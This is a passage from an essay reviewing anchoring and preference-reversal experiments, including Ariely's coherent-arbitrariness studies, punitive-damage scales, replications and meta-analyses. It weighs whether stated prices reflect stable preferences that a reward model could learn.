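Each set of prices is orderly, but the two orders are opposite. Someone who would pay more for a longer reading prefers six minutes to three, three to one, and one to none. Someone who wants more compensation for a longer reading likes no reading best and six minutes least. Here the anchoring question changed the sign and the ordering as well as the level. The two groups shared only the rule that the payment should be larger for a longer reading, whether they were paying or being paid.

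Stable preferences could produce the same averages, however. Suppose some students liked poetry and others disliked it. Those who disliked it might answer $0 when asked how much they would pay, and those who liked it might answer $0 when asked how much they would need to be paid. Both averages would still rise with duration. Ariely and colleagues do not report whether students could answer with a negative amount.

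The third study avoids this problem. Eighty-one MIT students heard a one-minute sample and then saw a sheet with two questions, one about being paid and one about paying. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit answered the question about being paid, and the rest answered the one about paying, so everyone could see that the assignment was random. All of them then went through the same list of 21 prices, from receiving $10 to paying $10. Of those who had first considered paying, 49% would attend for free, compared with 9% of those who had first considered being paid.

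A question that students knew to be random therefore changed whether many of them wanted to go. But even after the question about paying, half the students would not attend for free. On average, students wanted to be paid $1.13 to attend if they had considered paying and $4.46 if they had considered being paid. If neither question pushed anyone in the opposite direction, the choice of question determined whether about 40% of the class would attend for free, while most of the rest would have stayed away either way. The study included only one length of reading, so the evidence for opposite orderings still comes from the second study.

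Ariely and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous experience, and they accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad. But some students would have ranked a longer reading as better or worse than a shorter one depending on which question they had answered first. For those students, it is hard to see how a reward model could be wrong about whether a longer reading is better.

### Consistent choices without underlying preferences

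Economists often describe preferences with ordinal utility, numbers that record only how a person ranks things. Its only psychological assumption is that people choose consistently. Ariely and colleagues conclude that ordinal utility may describe choices correctly in narrow circumstances without revealing any real preference behind them. They also reject the inference, central to welfare economics, that a person who chooses A over B will be better off with A.

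They argue that people respond sensibly to changes they notice and much less to levels. They cite the economist John Rae, who observed in 1834 that a sudden tax on a particular wine might make people drink much less of it, but a tax that began small and rose slowly might not. A researcher who saw only the sudden tax would conclude that drinkers knew what the wine was worth to them.

This view doesn't easily explain why people with different anchors still agree on many orderings. In Experiment 1, for example, almost all the students priced the better wine higher, whatever their digits. A private first answer can explain why one student's prices are all high and another's are all low, but not why both students rank the bottles the same way. The imaginary student who accepts the average wine at $25 can infer that the better wine is worth more only because she already knows which wine is better.

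Defenders of imprinting can reply that these orderings may reflect only quality cues that everyone had, such as the wines' ratings or the length of a noise, rather than a shared preference.

The reply works well for the wines, but the poetry studies show its limits. The length of a reading was as visible as the length of a noise, yet students who had first considered paying to attend offered more for longer readings, while those who had first considered being paid asked for more to sit through them. A visible cue produces agreement only if people also agree on whether more of the thing is better or worse. People did agree that a higher wine rating was better, and they must have believed this before the experiment, since their first answers could not have supplied it.

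## The view that attitudes are stable and only the response scale is arbitrary

Another view of the 2003 results is that people already have a stable attitude, or degree of liking or disliking, before they are asked, and lack only a rule for turning it into a number. An anchor then changes the number they state but not how they feel. This easily explains why students with very different anchors agreed about which wine was better.

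### Loudness with no reference tone

The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities such as sound energy relate to sensations. The psychologist S. S. Stevens made a method called ratio scaling standard. People listen to tones and give each one a number, giving a tone that sounds twice as loud twice the number. The scale starts at zero and has no upper limit. The experimenter usually plays a reference tone and assigns it a number, called the modulus.

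Without a modulus, people choose their own. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, give the example of one person who rates something at 200 and another who rates it at 10. If the first person then rates something new at 500, the second will probably rate it at about 25. Their numbers differ by a factor of 20, which looks like disagreement, but both people judge the new thing to be two and a half times as intense as the first.

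### Punitive damages in ratings and in dollars

American juries may face the same problem when they set punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. The dollar scale also starts at zero and has no upper limit, and nobody tells jurors how many dollars match a given degree of wrongdoing. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tested whether this could explain why awards vary so much.

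They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each of them ten short cases in which an injured customer had sued a company. They varied the size of the company and, in some cases, the severity of the injury, which made 28 versions in all. They told participants to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, and another rated how severely the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount in dollars.

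The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each version of a case and taking the median as the verdict. They repeated this many times and calculated how closely one set of 28 verdicts matched another.

| Question | Correlation between sets of 12-person juries | Correlation between sets of 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| How outrageous? | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| How much punishment? | 0.89 | 0.97 |
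| How many dollars? | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the case with the highest punishment ratings, the median award was $2 million, but 95% of simulated juries fell between $500,000 and $15 million. Differences between social groups do not explain the spread. Men and women, and people of different ethnic groups and incomes, ranked the cases in almost the same order of deserved punishment. Women's punishment ratings were about 0.4 points higher on average, so even on a scale with fixed ends, people agreed more about the order than about the level.

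The individual answers fit the same explanation. According to Read the Sequences' *Unbounded Scales, Huge Jury Awards, and Futurism*, which summarizes the 1998 paper, differences between the cases accounted for 49% of the variation in punishment ratings but only 6% of the variation in dollar awards. When the researchers used the rank order of the awards instead of the amounts, the figure rose to 51%. People therefore agreed about as much on how the awards ranked as they did on the punishment ratings, even though they agreed much less on the dollar amounts.

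The jump from 6% to 51% probably overstates the role of personal scales, because ranking also removes the influence of a few enormous awards that can outweigh all the others in raw dollars. Sunstein and colleagues accept that real jury awards are fairly predictable when expressed as logarithms, which shrink the largest amounts. They also caution that people may agree less about other kinds of cases, such as discrimination.

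### Prices as expressions of attitude

In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999), Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade applied the same reasoning to prices. When survey respondents say what they would pay to protect a species, the researchers argue, they are mostly expressing how strongly they feel about it, much as they might with a rating or a frown. They write any such response as

X = A + S + e

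where X is the response, A is the underlying feeling, S is whatever is specific to that way of responding, and e is error. If A accounts for most of the variation, different questions should put things in much the same order.

One test used 37 public issues, such as the threat that pollution poses to the peregrine falcon. Each of 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum answered one kind of question about some of the issues: how much they would pay to help, how strongly they supported government action, how much satisfaction they would get from contributing, or how important the problem was. The ranking by average willingness to pay (WTP) correlated at 0.84 with the rankings by support and satisfaction, and at 0.76 with the ranking by importance. The researchers estimated the reliability of the WTP ranking at 0.87, so changing the question altered the order of the issues only a little more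 than sampling error would.

Company size in the punitive damages study is an example of S. People awarded an average of about $1 million against large companies and about $526,000 against medium-sized ones, but company size had no significant effect on their ratings of outrage or punishment. They apparently reasoned that it takes a larger fine to punish a larger company equally.

These results are limited as evidence about individual preferences because averages over dozens of people hide much of the disagreement between individuals, and because the answers were hypothetical. Kahneman and colleagues allow that one could accept their account of survey answers and still think that standard economic theory describes decisions with real consequences. Most of the prices in the 2003 experiments did have real consequences, since people could end up hearing the noise.

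### A formula for the response scale

The view is easier to test as a formula:

log(stated value) = a + b · u(item)

Here u(item) is the strength of a person's attitude to an item. The number a sets the general level of that person's answers on that occasion, and b sets how strongly the answers respond to differences in attitude. Sunstein and colleagues used a formula of this type to convert punishment ratings into dollars. In the typical case, the converted ratings of 12 people estimated the whole sample's median award with less than half the error of dollar answers from 12 people. Sunstein and colleagues tested the formula on the same data they used to fit it, which probably makes it look somewhat more accurate than it is.

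Suppose a person's attitudes to three wines have strengths of 1, 2 and 3. With logarithms to base 2, raising a by 1 doubles every price.

| a | b | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | Wine 2 ÷ wine 1 | Wine 2 − wine 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $8 | $16 | $32 | 2 | $8 |
| 3 | 1 | $16 | $32 | $64 | 2 | $16 |
| 2 | 2 | $16 | $64 | $256 | 4 | $48 |
| 2 | 0.5 | $5.66 | $8 | $11.31 | 1.41 | $2.34 |

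Changing a alters the level and the dollar gaps but not the ratios or the order. Changing b alters the ratios too. As long as b stays above zero, the order stays the same, and in every row the price still changes by the same factor from wine 1 to wine 2 as from wine 2 to wine 3. Someone choosing between two of the wines doesn't need a number, so on this view a choice reveals the order of a person's attitudes whatever a is.

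The 2003 experiments appear to show changes of both types. The ratio of the two wine prices was almost the same in the lowest and highest fifths of the class, as it would be if only a changed. But in the auction in Experiment 4, the ratio between bids for long and short noises was larger after a high anchor than after a low one. For the formula to fit these bids, b must be about one and a half times as large after the high anchor.

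What people compare an item with may also affect b. In the punitive damages study, people who judged a case before seeing any others tended to place it nearer the middle of the scale, so their ratings distinguished less between mild and serious cases. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later experiment with about 3,000 people in which discussion had the opposite effect. Groups of six gave serious cases harsher punishment ratings, and mild cases more lenient ones, than their median member had given before the discussion. The discussion may have changed how people used the scale, but it may also have changed how they felt. If their feelings changed, their attitudes are less stable than the view assumes.

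The formula also requires *a* to be the same for every item a person prices. If *a* were 4 for wine 1 and 2 for wine 2, the prices would be $32 and $16, and the worse wine would cost more. Experiment 1 could not test this, because each student had the same anchor for all six products.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula can't explain whether a person would pay for a thing or ask to be paid. It produces only positive numbers, so the person must already know which. Multiplying a price by a positive number can't turn a wish to attend an event into a wish to stay away. Yet in the third poetry study, far more students would attend a free reading after considering paying than after considering being paid. Zero dollars means the same thing however a person stretches the dollar scale, so the first question must have affected more than the scale for those students.

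### Anchors that change the scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that anchors in general work by distorting the response scale. For example, someone who has just thought about a 10-pound cat may feel that 500 pounds is a lot, and so give a lower weight for a giraffe while picturing the same giraffe. In their experiments, considering a number changed people's later answers on the same scale but not their related judgments on other scales.

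*Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021) presents evidence against this theory. People considered anchors for various objects and answered 12 other questions on the same scale before estimating the objects themselves. Each estimate still moved toward the anchor for that object, while the number they had considered just before the estimate had little effect. If anchors only stretched or shrank the scale, the most recent numbers should have mattered most. The finding also suggests that *a* can differ from item to item, so anchors could change the order of people's answers as well as the level.

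The 2003 paper contains two more direct tests of whether an anchor changes how people feel. After the students in Experiment 3 had priced the noise, Ariely and colleagues asked them to rank it among ten everyday annoyances, such as buying spoiled milk or running out of toothpaste. Five minutes of the noise came second on average, behind missing a bus by a few seconds. The anchor had strongly affected the students' prices, but it did not significantly affect their rankings of the noise (the correlation between anchor and rank was −0.10).

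With 90 students, a correlation of −0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.11. The anchor's effect on prices corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so its effect on annoyance was probably weaker, but not necessarily zero. If a rank of 1 meant most annoying, as in the published list, students with higher anchors found the noise slightly more annoying, though chance could easily explain the difference.

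In Experiment 5, 44 students priced three sounds and then each put a finger in a vise. The experimenter tightened the vise until it began to hurt, then tightened it one millimeter more. The students heard the first sound again, answered the same anchoring question, and chose between 30 seconds of the sound and 30 seconds of the vise. Among those whose first anchor was 10 cents, 72% chose the sound, compared with 64% of those whose first anchor was 90 cents.

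The difference is not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to detect any but a very large effect. If the two groups were equal in size, the percentages correspond to about 16 and 14 students. The result is compatible with a true difference of up to 36 percentage points in the direction expected if a high anchor made the sound seem worse, or up to 18 points in the other direction. If the anchor had cut the share choosing the sound from 75% to 55%, an experiment of this size would have detected the change only about three times in ten. Detecting a real difference as small as the one observed would take roughly 400 people in each group.

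Neither test distinguishes this view from imprinting. If people keep their answers consistent only among similar decisions, as Ariely and colleagues think, a student's first price would affect later prices but not a choice involving a vise, even if the student had no stable attitude to the noise.

If anchors act on the scale, removing the numbers from people's answers should remove the effect. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in total, mainly to test whether time pressure strengthens anchoring. They found clear anchoring in the two studies where people typed numbers. In one of these, people's estimates of river lengths were about 1,567 km longer on average after high anchors than after low ones.

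The researchers report that anchoring disappeared in the two studies that used other formats. In one, people judged distances between cities on a visual scale. The researchers' own overview of the four studies, however, lists that result as mixed. In the other, people chose whether a grid contained more of the letter b or the letter d, and the anchors had no effect.

The view predicts this pattern, but the pattern is only suggestive. The studies differed in subject matter as well as format, so the format may not explain why the anchors failed. The river anchors also came with a true hint that the real length was above or below them, so they were not irrelevant numbers. All four studies asked people about facts, where an answer can be wrong, rather than about what something was worth to them.

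### What a dollar already means

Ariely and colleagues anticipated the comparison with Stevens and rejected it. They argue that people who come to a laboratory have no idea what a loudness of 100 points means, so their points will naturally differ. But everyone has spent money and should know what a dollar is worth in other small pleasures and conveniences. If the researchers had asked for points, they write, the results would have been "predictable and uninteresting". They add that the same pattern appeared in Experiment 6, where people traded seconds of noise against ounces of a foul drink, and neither unit is arbitrary.

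A defender of the view can answer that knowing what money buys is different from knowing how much money matches a feeling. A juror may know what $1 million would buy for her family and still have no idea how much paying it would hurt a corporation. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which awards for pain and suffering varied much less when people first learned what others had received for similar injuries. Such a reference point makes awards more consistent, but their level is no less arbitrary, since a different reference point might have produced equal agreement on a different amount.

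The defense works less well for the students who priced the noise, because they were deciding what would happen to themselves. If a student had a stable dislike of the noise and a stable liking for 50 cents, and could compare the two, whether to accept 50 cents would already be settled. For an anchor to change the price, the student must have had no stable way to weigh the noise against the money, which is a gap in the preference itself and not just in how it was expressed. As a result, the low-anchor group in Experiment 2 heard more of the noise.

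A weaker version of the view survives this objection. People may have stable attitudes to longer and shorter noises, or to better and worse wines, without having a stable exchange rate between either and money. A reward model could then be wrong about which of two wines a person prefers, but it could not be wrong about a price that depended on the missing exchange rate.

The exchange rate should be steadier for things that people often see for sale. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* argues that a request for a price makes people think of outside standards, such as what similar goods cost in shops. A noise has no such standard, so anchors should affect its price more than the price of a keyboard or a box of chocolates. The 2003 experiments do not show this. In Experiment 3, students with high digits asked for 62%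 more to hear the noise than students with low digits did. That is within the range of 57% to 107% for the shop goods in Experiment 1. Either market prices gave those students little guidance, or the effect on ordinary goods is usually smaller than it was in Experiment 1.

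## The view that prices are steadier than the first experiments suggested

Later experiments mostly support the second explanation. When other researchers repeated the 2003 experiments, anchors usually changed prices less than in the originals, and sometimes had no measurable effect. If the true effect is small, stated prices reflect what people value more closely than the first results implied.

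The replications do not all agree, however. Some of the disagreement is due to small samples, and some may depend on whether participants believed the anchor was random.

### Shop goods and lotteries at UCLA

Fudenberg and colleagues ran four experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each participant drew a random number from 0 to 99 on a computer, copied it beside six items, and then answered the same two types of question as the MBA students. The researchers avoided social security digits because some people in a pilot had worried about privacy.

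In the first experiment, 79 people stated selling prices for six goods, including a keyboard and a box of chocolates. The correlation between anchor and price was statistically significant for only one of them, a financial calculator, at 0.21. In the second, 78 people stated buying prices, as in the original. For five of the six goods, the 20% of people with the highest anchors named a lower average price than the 20% with the lowest. The third experiment repeated the first without explaining why it was in people's interest to price honestly, in case the explanation had weakened the effect. Again, one of the six correlations was significant. In the fourth, 108 people priced lotteries, such as a 50% chance of winning $100, and no correlation was larger than about 0.08.

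Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is real but small. They noted that in the first experiment, for all six goods, people with the highest numbers asked for more than people with the lowest. But the same people priced every good, and the top fifth had only 14 people, so a few who asked for a lot could have produced the whole pattern.

The anchors may not have been entirely random either. In the lottery experiment, 34 of the 108 participants wrote down a number of 80 or more, when about 22 would be expected by chance. One participant complained that others had pressed the key repeatedly, which could benefit them because they might get to sell at the price the number set. The results were similar when the researchers left out the most suspicious answers.

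### The noise experiment in Bologna

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated Experiment 2 with 116 students at the University of Bologna, using the original recording. Students who had considered 50 cents asked for 25.2 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 19.6. The difference was 29%, compared with 50% in the original, and could easily be due to chance. Like Ariely and colleagues, the researchers counted every price above 100 cents as 101. Without that adjustment, the two averages were almost identical.

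*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, disputed that the replication had failed. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less. A low anchor could hardly push such prices down, and rounding to the nearest 5 cents would hide small differences. The length of the noise also affected prices less in Bologna than at MIT, and the anchor's effect was about as large relative to the effect of length in both places.

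Their objection is sound. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −4 to 15 cents, so the experiment was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from an increase of about three quarters over the low-anchor price.

No one can compare the two experiments in detail either, because the original data for Experiment 2 are lost. Maniadis and colleagues also found that the published test doesn't fit the sample. It implies 128 people in the two anchor groups, but the experiment had only 132 people in three groups, so two groups would have about 88.

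They argue more broadly that a single striking result should not settle a question. Suppose that one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, that experiments detect 80% of true effects, and that 5% of false hypotheses pass by luck. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 of the 100 true ones pass, as do 45 of the 900 false ones, so 64% of those that pass are true. If the experiments are small and detect only 20% of true effects, 31% of those that pass are true. But if a hypothesis passes two independent experiments that each detect 80% of true effects, the chance that it is true rises to about 97%.

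The 2003 paper had stronger evidence than a single result in this example, because it reported several experiments with clear results. But one team ran all of them, and the calculation requires independent experiments.

### A die and a bottle of wine

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, made the randomness of the anchor hard to doubt. Each of 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to set a price, normally in front of the experimenter. A six and a four, for example, gave €6.40. They then considered whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and stated the least they would accept for it under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. The researchers preregistered their plan.

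People with numbers above the median asked for €6.07 on average, and people with numbers below it asked for €5.79, a ratio of 1.05. The ratio between the top and bottom fifths was 1.07. In Experiment 1, the ratios were 1.57 to 2.07 for the halves and 2.2 to 3.5 for the fifths.

These ratios exaggerate the contrast, because the anchors in Amsterdam stopped at €9.90 and those in Experiment 1 went up to $99. A fairer comparison is how much the price changes for each extra dollar or euro in the anchor. For the average wine in Experiment 1, comparing the top and bottom fifths gives an estimate of about 24 cents per dollar. An effect of that size in Amsterdam would have produced a ratio of only about 1.2 between the halves. The actual estimate was 2 cents per euro, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents, so the effect was smaller on this measure too. Unlike the Bologna experiment,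 the Amsterdam experiment was large enough to rule out an effect the size of the original.

The participants then traded wine in markets of two or eight people and priced it again. The die had no measurable influence on their prices, but trading moved their prices toward those of the people they had traded with. The average distance from the group's original mean fell from €2.06 to €1.64.

### Experiments that found the effect again

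In 2010, Bergman and colleagues repeated Experiment 1 with 116 students in Sweden, again using social security digits. The anchor significantly affected prices for five of the six products, according to Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. They then ran three experiments to find out why the results in Sweden and at UCLA differed.

The first experiment recruited 116 undergraduates, some in class and others through a recruitment system. Some used social security digits as the anchor, and others drew a card from a deck numbered 0 to 99. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average price by about 19 cents, and neither the recruitment method nor the source of the number made a significant difference.

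In the second, one class was told it was learning to measure demand, and another that it was taking part in an experiment. The effect was about 23 cents per dollar, whatever the students had been told. In the third, students drew a separate card for each product, and about half first recalled what they had paid for similar things. The effect was still about 26 cents per dollar, and recalling past prices, which should have been a better guide than a random number, did not significantly reduce it.

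The gap between the anchors' percentiles, among the prices people named, helped to explain why the results varied. Two anchors are unlikely to lead to different prices if both are far above what anyone would pay. In the first experiment, $25 was at the 91st percentile of the prices students named for the chocolates, and $75 was at the 99th. For the keyboard, $25 was at the 24th percentile and $75 at the 91st. Across the experiments that Yoon and colleagues compared, anchors had a stronger effect when the gap was wider. The UCLA goods had the smallest gaps on average, which may explain part of the weak anchoring there. Small gaps can't explain the Amsterdam result, where the average price was near the middle of the range that the die covered.

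### Two meta-analyses and a disputed category

Two meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments, seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies from 24 articles and found an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and price. The correlation was 0.21 for anchors they classed as random, 0.28 for fixed numbers that the experimenter did not explain, and 0.42 for numbers related to the item, such as a price that someone else had supposedly paid.

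A correlation of 0.21 means random anchors are associated with about 4% of the variation in prices, compared with 10% to 27% in Experiment 1. Even 4% may be an overestimate, because small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, though a formal test did not confirm that they were missing.

For the other meta-analysis, in their 2020 article, Ioannidis and colleagues took experiments with real consequences from papers that cite the 2003 study. They sorted the experiments by whether participants might have thought the anchor was informative. Anchors had a clear effect when participants might have thought so, and none when the number was transparently random. The table shows the main experiments. The ratios come from this meta-analysis, except the two for the noise, which come from the original reports.

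| Experiment | People | Source of anchor | How Ioannidis and colleagues classed it | Price after high anchor ÷ price after low anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop goods, 2003 | 55 | Social security digits | Questionable | 1.71 |
| Noise, 2003 | 132 | Chosen by experimenter | Informative | 1.50 |
| Shop goods, Sweden | 116 | Social security digits | Questionable | 1.43 |
| Shop goods, Yoon and colleagues | 392 | Cards or social security digits | Questionable | 1.30 |
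| Noise, Bologna | 116 | Chosen by experimenter | Informative | 1.29 |
| Wine, Amsterdam | 316 | Die | Uninformative | 1.05 |
| Shop goods, UCLA (selling) | 158 | Computer | Uninformative | 1.00 |
| Shop goods, UCLA (buying) | 78 | Computer | Uninformative | 0.99 |
| Lotteries, UCLA | 108 | Computer | Uninformative | 0.96 |

The finding about transparently random anchors depends on the last four rows, which come from only two papers. The two meta-analyses disagree mainly about which other experiments belong in that group. Li and colleagues counted social security digits as random. Ioannidis and colleagues counted them as questionable, because some participants in earlier research had thought the digits meant something. They also counted the experiments by Yoon and colleagues as questionable, because the instructions did not rule out a link between the random number and the true price.

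This decision is debatable for the cards. In the first two experiments, students wrote the same number beside six different products before seeing any of them. They had little reason to think that number was the right price for both a box of chocolates and a keyboard. If the cards count as transparently random, then such anchors do sometimes affect prices.

The first experiment by Yoon and colleagues also tested the distinction directly. If social security digits affect prices because they seem meaningful, they should have a larger effect than cards. The estimated effect of the digits was about 3 cents per dollar smaller than that of the cards, and the 95% confidence interval rules out an effect more than 11 cents per dollar larger. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that digits add 20 cents per dollar and random draws add nothing.

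Still, participants at UCLA and in Amsterdam may have been surer that their numbers were random. The UCLA instructions for the lotteries stated that the computer had generated the price randomly, and people in Amsterdam rolled the die themselves. Nobody knows how much this mattered, if at all, because the two groups of experiments also differed in other ways.

### Whether people take the anchor for a hint

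Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that anchors affect prices because people mistake them for information. A buyer who doesn't know what a design book is worth might take an offer at $60 as a sign that it is expensive. If so, the buyer may have stable preferences but misread the evidence. Under imprinting, by contrast, even a number people know is meaningless can shape what they want.

The inference account fits Li and colleagues' finding that anchors had larger effects when they were more relevant to the item. It can also explain why the anchors in Yoon and Fong's experiments affected prices for weeks, even among people who had forgotten the number. Someone who has concluded that a mouse is a cheap product can keep that belief without remembering why.

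Other findings are harder to explain this way. In one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, a third of participants thought their social security digits were informative, but they didn't show stronger anchoring than the rest. In another, the 15% who thought so did show stronger anchoring. Suppose that a third of the MBA students in Experiment 1 took their digits as a hint and the rest ignored them. To produce the average effect of 24 cents per dollar for the average wine, that third would have had to raise their prices by about 70 cents for each extra dollar in their number, close to adopting the number outright. For the keyboard, they would have had to raise them by more than a dollar. People may treat a number as informative without admitting or even noticing it, but this explanation requires many more people to do so than say they do.

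Another awkward result in the meta-analysis by Ioannidis and colleagues is that questionable anchors had a larger effect than informative ones. The researchers take this as a sign that people read many questionable anchors as informative, but that would better explain an equal effect than a larger one. They also acknowledge that the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment influenced estimates even though participants had watched it spin.

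The third Tom Sawyer study is a more direct test, since students could see that the question they answered depended on whether their last digit was odd or even. The question still had a large effect. Ioannidis and colleagues class this anchor as questionable too, but students could hardly learn from an odd digit whether they would enjoy a poetry reading.

The study is good evidence that a question can change what people want even when they know it was assigned at random. It is weaker evidence about the effect of numbers, because both groups considered the same sum and differed only in who would pay it. Thinking about paying for a reading may remind people of its attractions in a way that a random price for wine does not. The inference account probably explains much of the effect of anchors that experimenters choose, but it doesn't explain this result.

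### How far to rely on the original data

According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), journals have retracted two other papers that Ariely co-authored. They retracted a 2012 paper on dishonesty over concerns about fabricated data, and a 2002 paper on deadlines after *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) and a second post by the same writers reported evidence of data tampering. Ariely has said that the data for the 2002 paper cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened.

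Neither retraction concerns the anchoring experiments. But nobody can recheck the lost data from Experiment 2, and the p-curve of the 2003 paper tests for selective reporting, not for faults in the data. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from independent replications. The Swedish experiment and those by Yoon and colleagues are enough to show that anchors can affect prices, though by less than in the 2003 paper.

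### What a smaller effect changes

If anchors usually have a smaller effect, the level of a price is partly informative. In the first experiment by Yoon and colleagues, undergraduates with anchors in the lowest fifth priced the keyboard at $36.66 on average, and those with anchors in the highest fifth priced it at $48.48. The MBA students' averages had run from about $16 to about $56, a range so wide that it is hard to say much about what the keyboard was worth to them. The narrower range makes it reasonable to say that the undergraduates valued it at roughly $35 to $50, and a model that predicted $5 or $200 would be wrong whichever anchor they had seen.

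The level is probably more stable for some items than for others. Among experiments with informative or questionable anchors, Ioannidis and colleagues found larger anchoring effects for unfamiliar things, such as noises and foul drinks, than for ordinary goods. One would expect this pattern if shop prices help people decide what price to name, but the 2003 experiments did not show it.

But a price that is steady for this reason may reflect what people know about shop prices more than what they want. The average selling price in Amsterdam was about €5.90, for bottles that had cost €6.00 or €7.50. Someone who never drinks wine but knows roughly what a bottle costs could have named a similar amount.

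Prices can also be unstable in other ways, even when anchoring is weak. The gamblers in Las Vegas valued the same two bets differently when they chose between them than when they priced them, though no random number was involved. The replications make levels more trustworthy when only an irrelevant number changes, but they provide much less reassurance when the type of question changes, such as from buying to selling or from pricing to choosing.

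## Whether orderings survive a change of question

A price that doesn't change when people see a random number may still change when they answer a different kind of question. The three views of the 2003 experiments lead to different predictions about whether the order of people's preferences also changes with the question. If consistency is only memory of a first answer, people should keep a stable order only among similar things that they judge together. If only the response scale is arbitrary, the order should be the same whatever the question, because every answer reflects the same attitudes. If valuations were fairly steady all along, the order should mostly stay the same, apart from errors.

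### Products of different kinds

In the 2003 experiment with shop goods, the order of products within each category was the same in all five groups of students, but some products from different categories switched order between groups, such as the design book and the better wine, or the chocolates and the trackball. Students whose social security digits were in the lowest fifth priced the chocolates above the trackball on average ($9.55 against $8.64), while those in the highest fifth priced them below it ($20.64 against $26.18).

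Ariely and colleagues claimed a stable order only within categories, and they did not test whether the switches in order between categories were larger than chance would produce. Each fifth had only about 11 students, so if one student in the lowest fifth had priced the trackball $11 higher, its average price there would have risen above that of the chocolates.

The difference between categories looks less important when the average prices of all the products are compared. The six products make 15 pairs, 13 of which combine different categories. Eight of those 13, including every pair with the keyboard, kept the same order in all five groups. The five that switched were no more than about $4 apart when averaged over the groups, while the two wines were about $7 apart and the keyboard and trackball about $16. The orders within categories may therefore have held because the price gaps were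 wide, not because the products were alike.

In the first two experiments by Yoon and colleagues, the average price was higher for a keyboard than for a mouse, and higher for a fancy dinner than for an ordinary one, in all ten groups of students. But the keyboard and the fancy dinner, which were only 14 cents apart on average in the first experiment, switched places repeatedly.

### Separate anchors for each product

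In all of these experiments, each student had the same number for all six products, which made the order easy to keep. Yoon and colleagues removed this help in their third experiment by giving each product its own deck of cards. A student might draw $8, $20 or $40 for the keyboard and $5, $15 or $30 for the mouse.

The researchers analyzed the size of the prices and not their order, but their estimate of the anchor's effect, about 26 cents per dollar, is enough to work out when separate anchors would reverse an order. Suppose each price is a fixed amount, v, plus 0.26 times the anchor. For products A and B,

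price of A − price of B = (v of A − v of B) + 0.26 × (anchor for A − anchor for B)

If both products have the same anchor, the last term is zero and the order cannot change. B overtakes A when B's anchor exceeds A's by more than the original gap divided by 0.26. The table applies this to the average prices from the first experiment. The last column assumes that each product's anchor is a separate random number from 0 to 99.

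| Order with the same anchor | Price gap | Difference in anchors needed to reverse it | Chance of a reversal with random anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard above mouse | $19.16 | $74 | 4% |
| Fancy dinner above ordinary dinner | $12.90 | $50 | 13% |
| Mouse above art book | $2.13 | $8 | 42% |
| Fancy dinner above keyboard | $0.14 | $1 | 50% |

The cards in the third experiment could have reversed the order of the mouse and the art book, since $5 for the mouse and $28 for the book would put the book ahead by almost $4. But they could not have reversed the order of the keyboard and the mouse, because even with $8 for the keyboard and $30 for the mouse, the keyboard would still be about $13 ahead.

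These figures are predictions about average prices, and they probably overstate the risk of reversal for pairs with a wide gap. A $74 anchor is far above what most students would pay for a mouse, and Yoon and colleagues found that anchors beyond the usual range of prices have less effect. The calculation also ignores what people know about the products. The two wines in the 2003 experiment were about $7 apart, so by this calculation a $27 difference between their anchors should reverse their order. But a student who has just heard the wines' ratings might keep them in order whatever the anchors were. The third experiment had no pair like the wines, so it could not show whether a visible difference in quality prevents a reversal.

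### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Changing the type of question can reverse an order even without an anchor. The gamblers in Las Vegas chose a safer bet and then asked a higher price for a riskier one, as subjects had already done in the laboratory. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings to produce this reversal. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average.

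In the first of three experiments, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

| Experiment | Prices | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher |
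|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (173 people) | Selling, imaginary | 51.0% | 11.6% | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 (66 people) | Buying, imaginary | 53.2% | 38.8% | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 (14 people) | Selling, real money | 57.1% | 29.8% | 32.1% | 4.8% |

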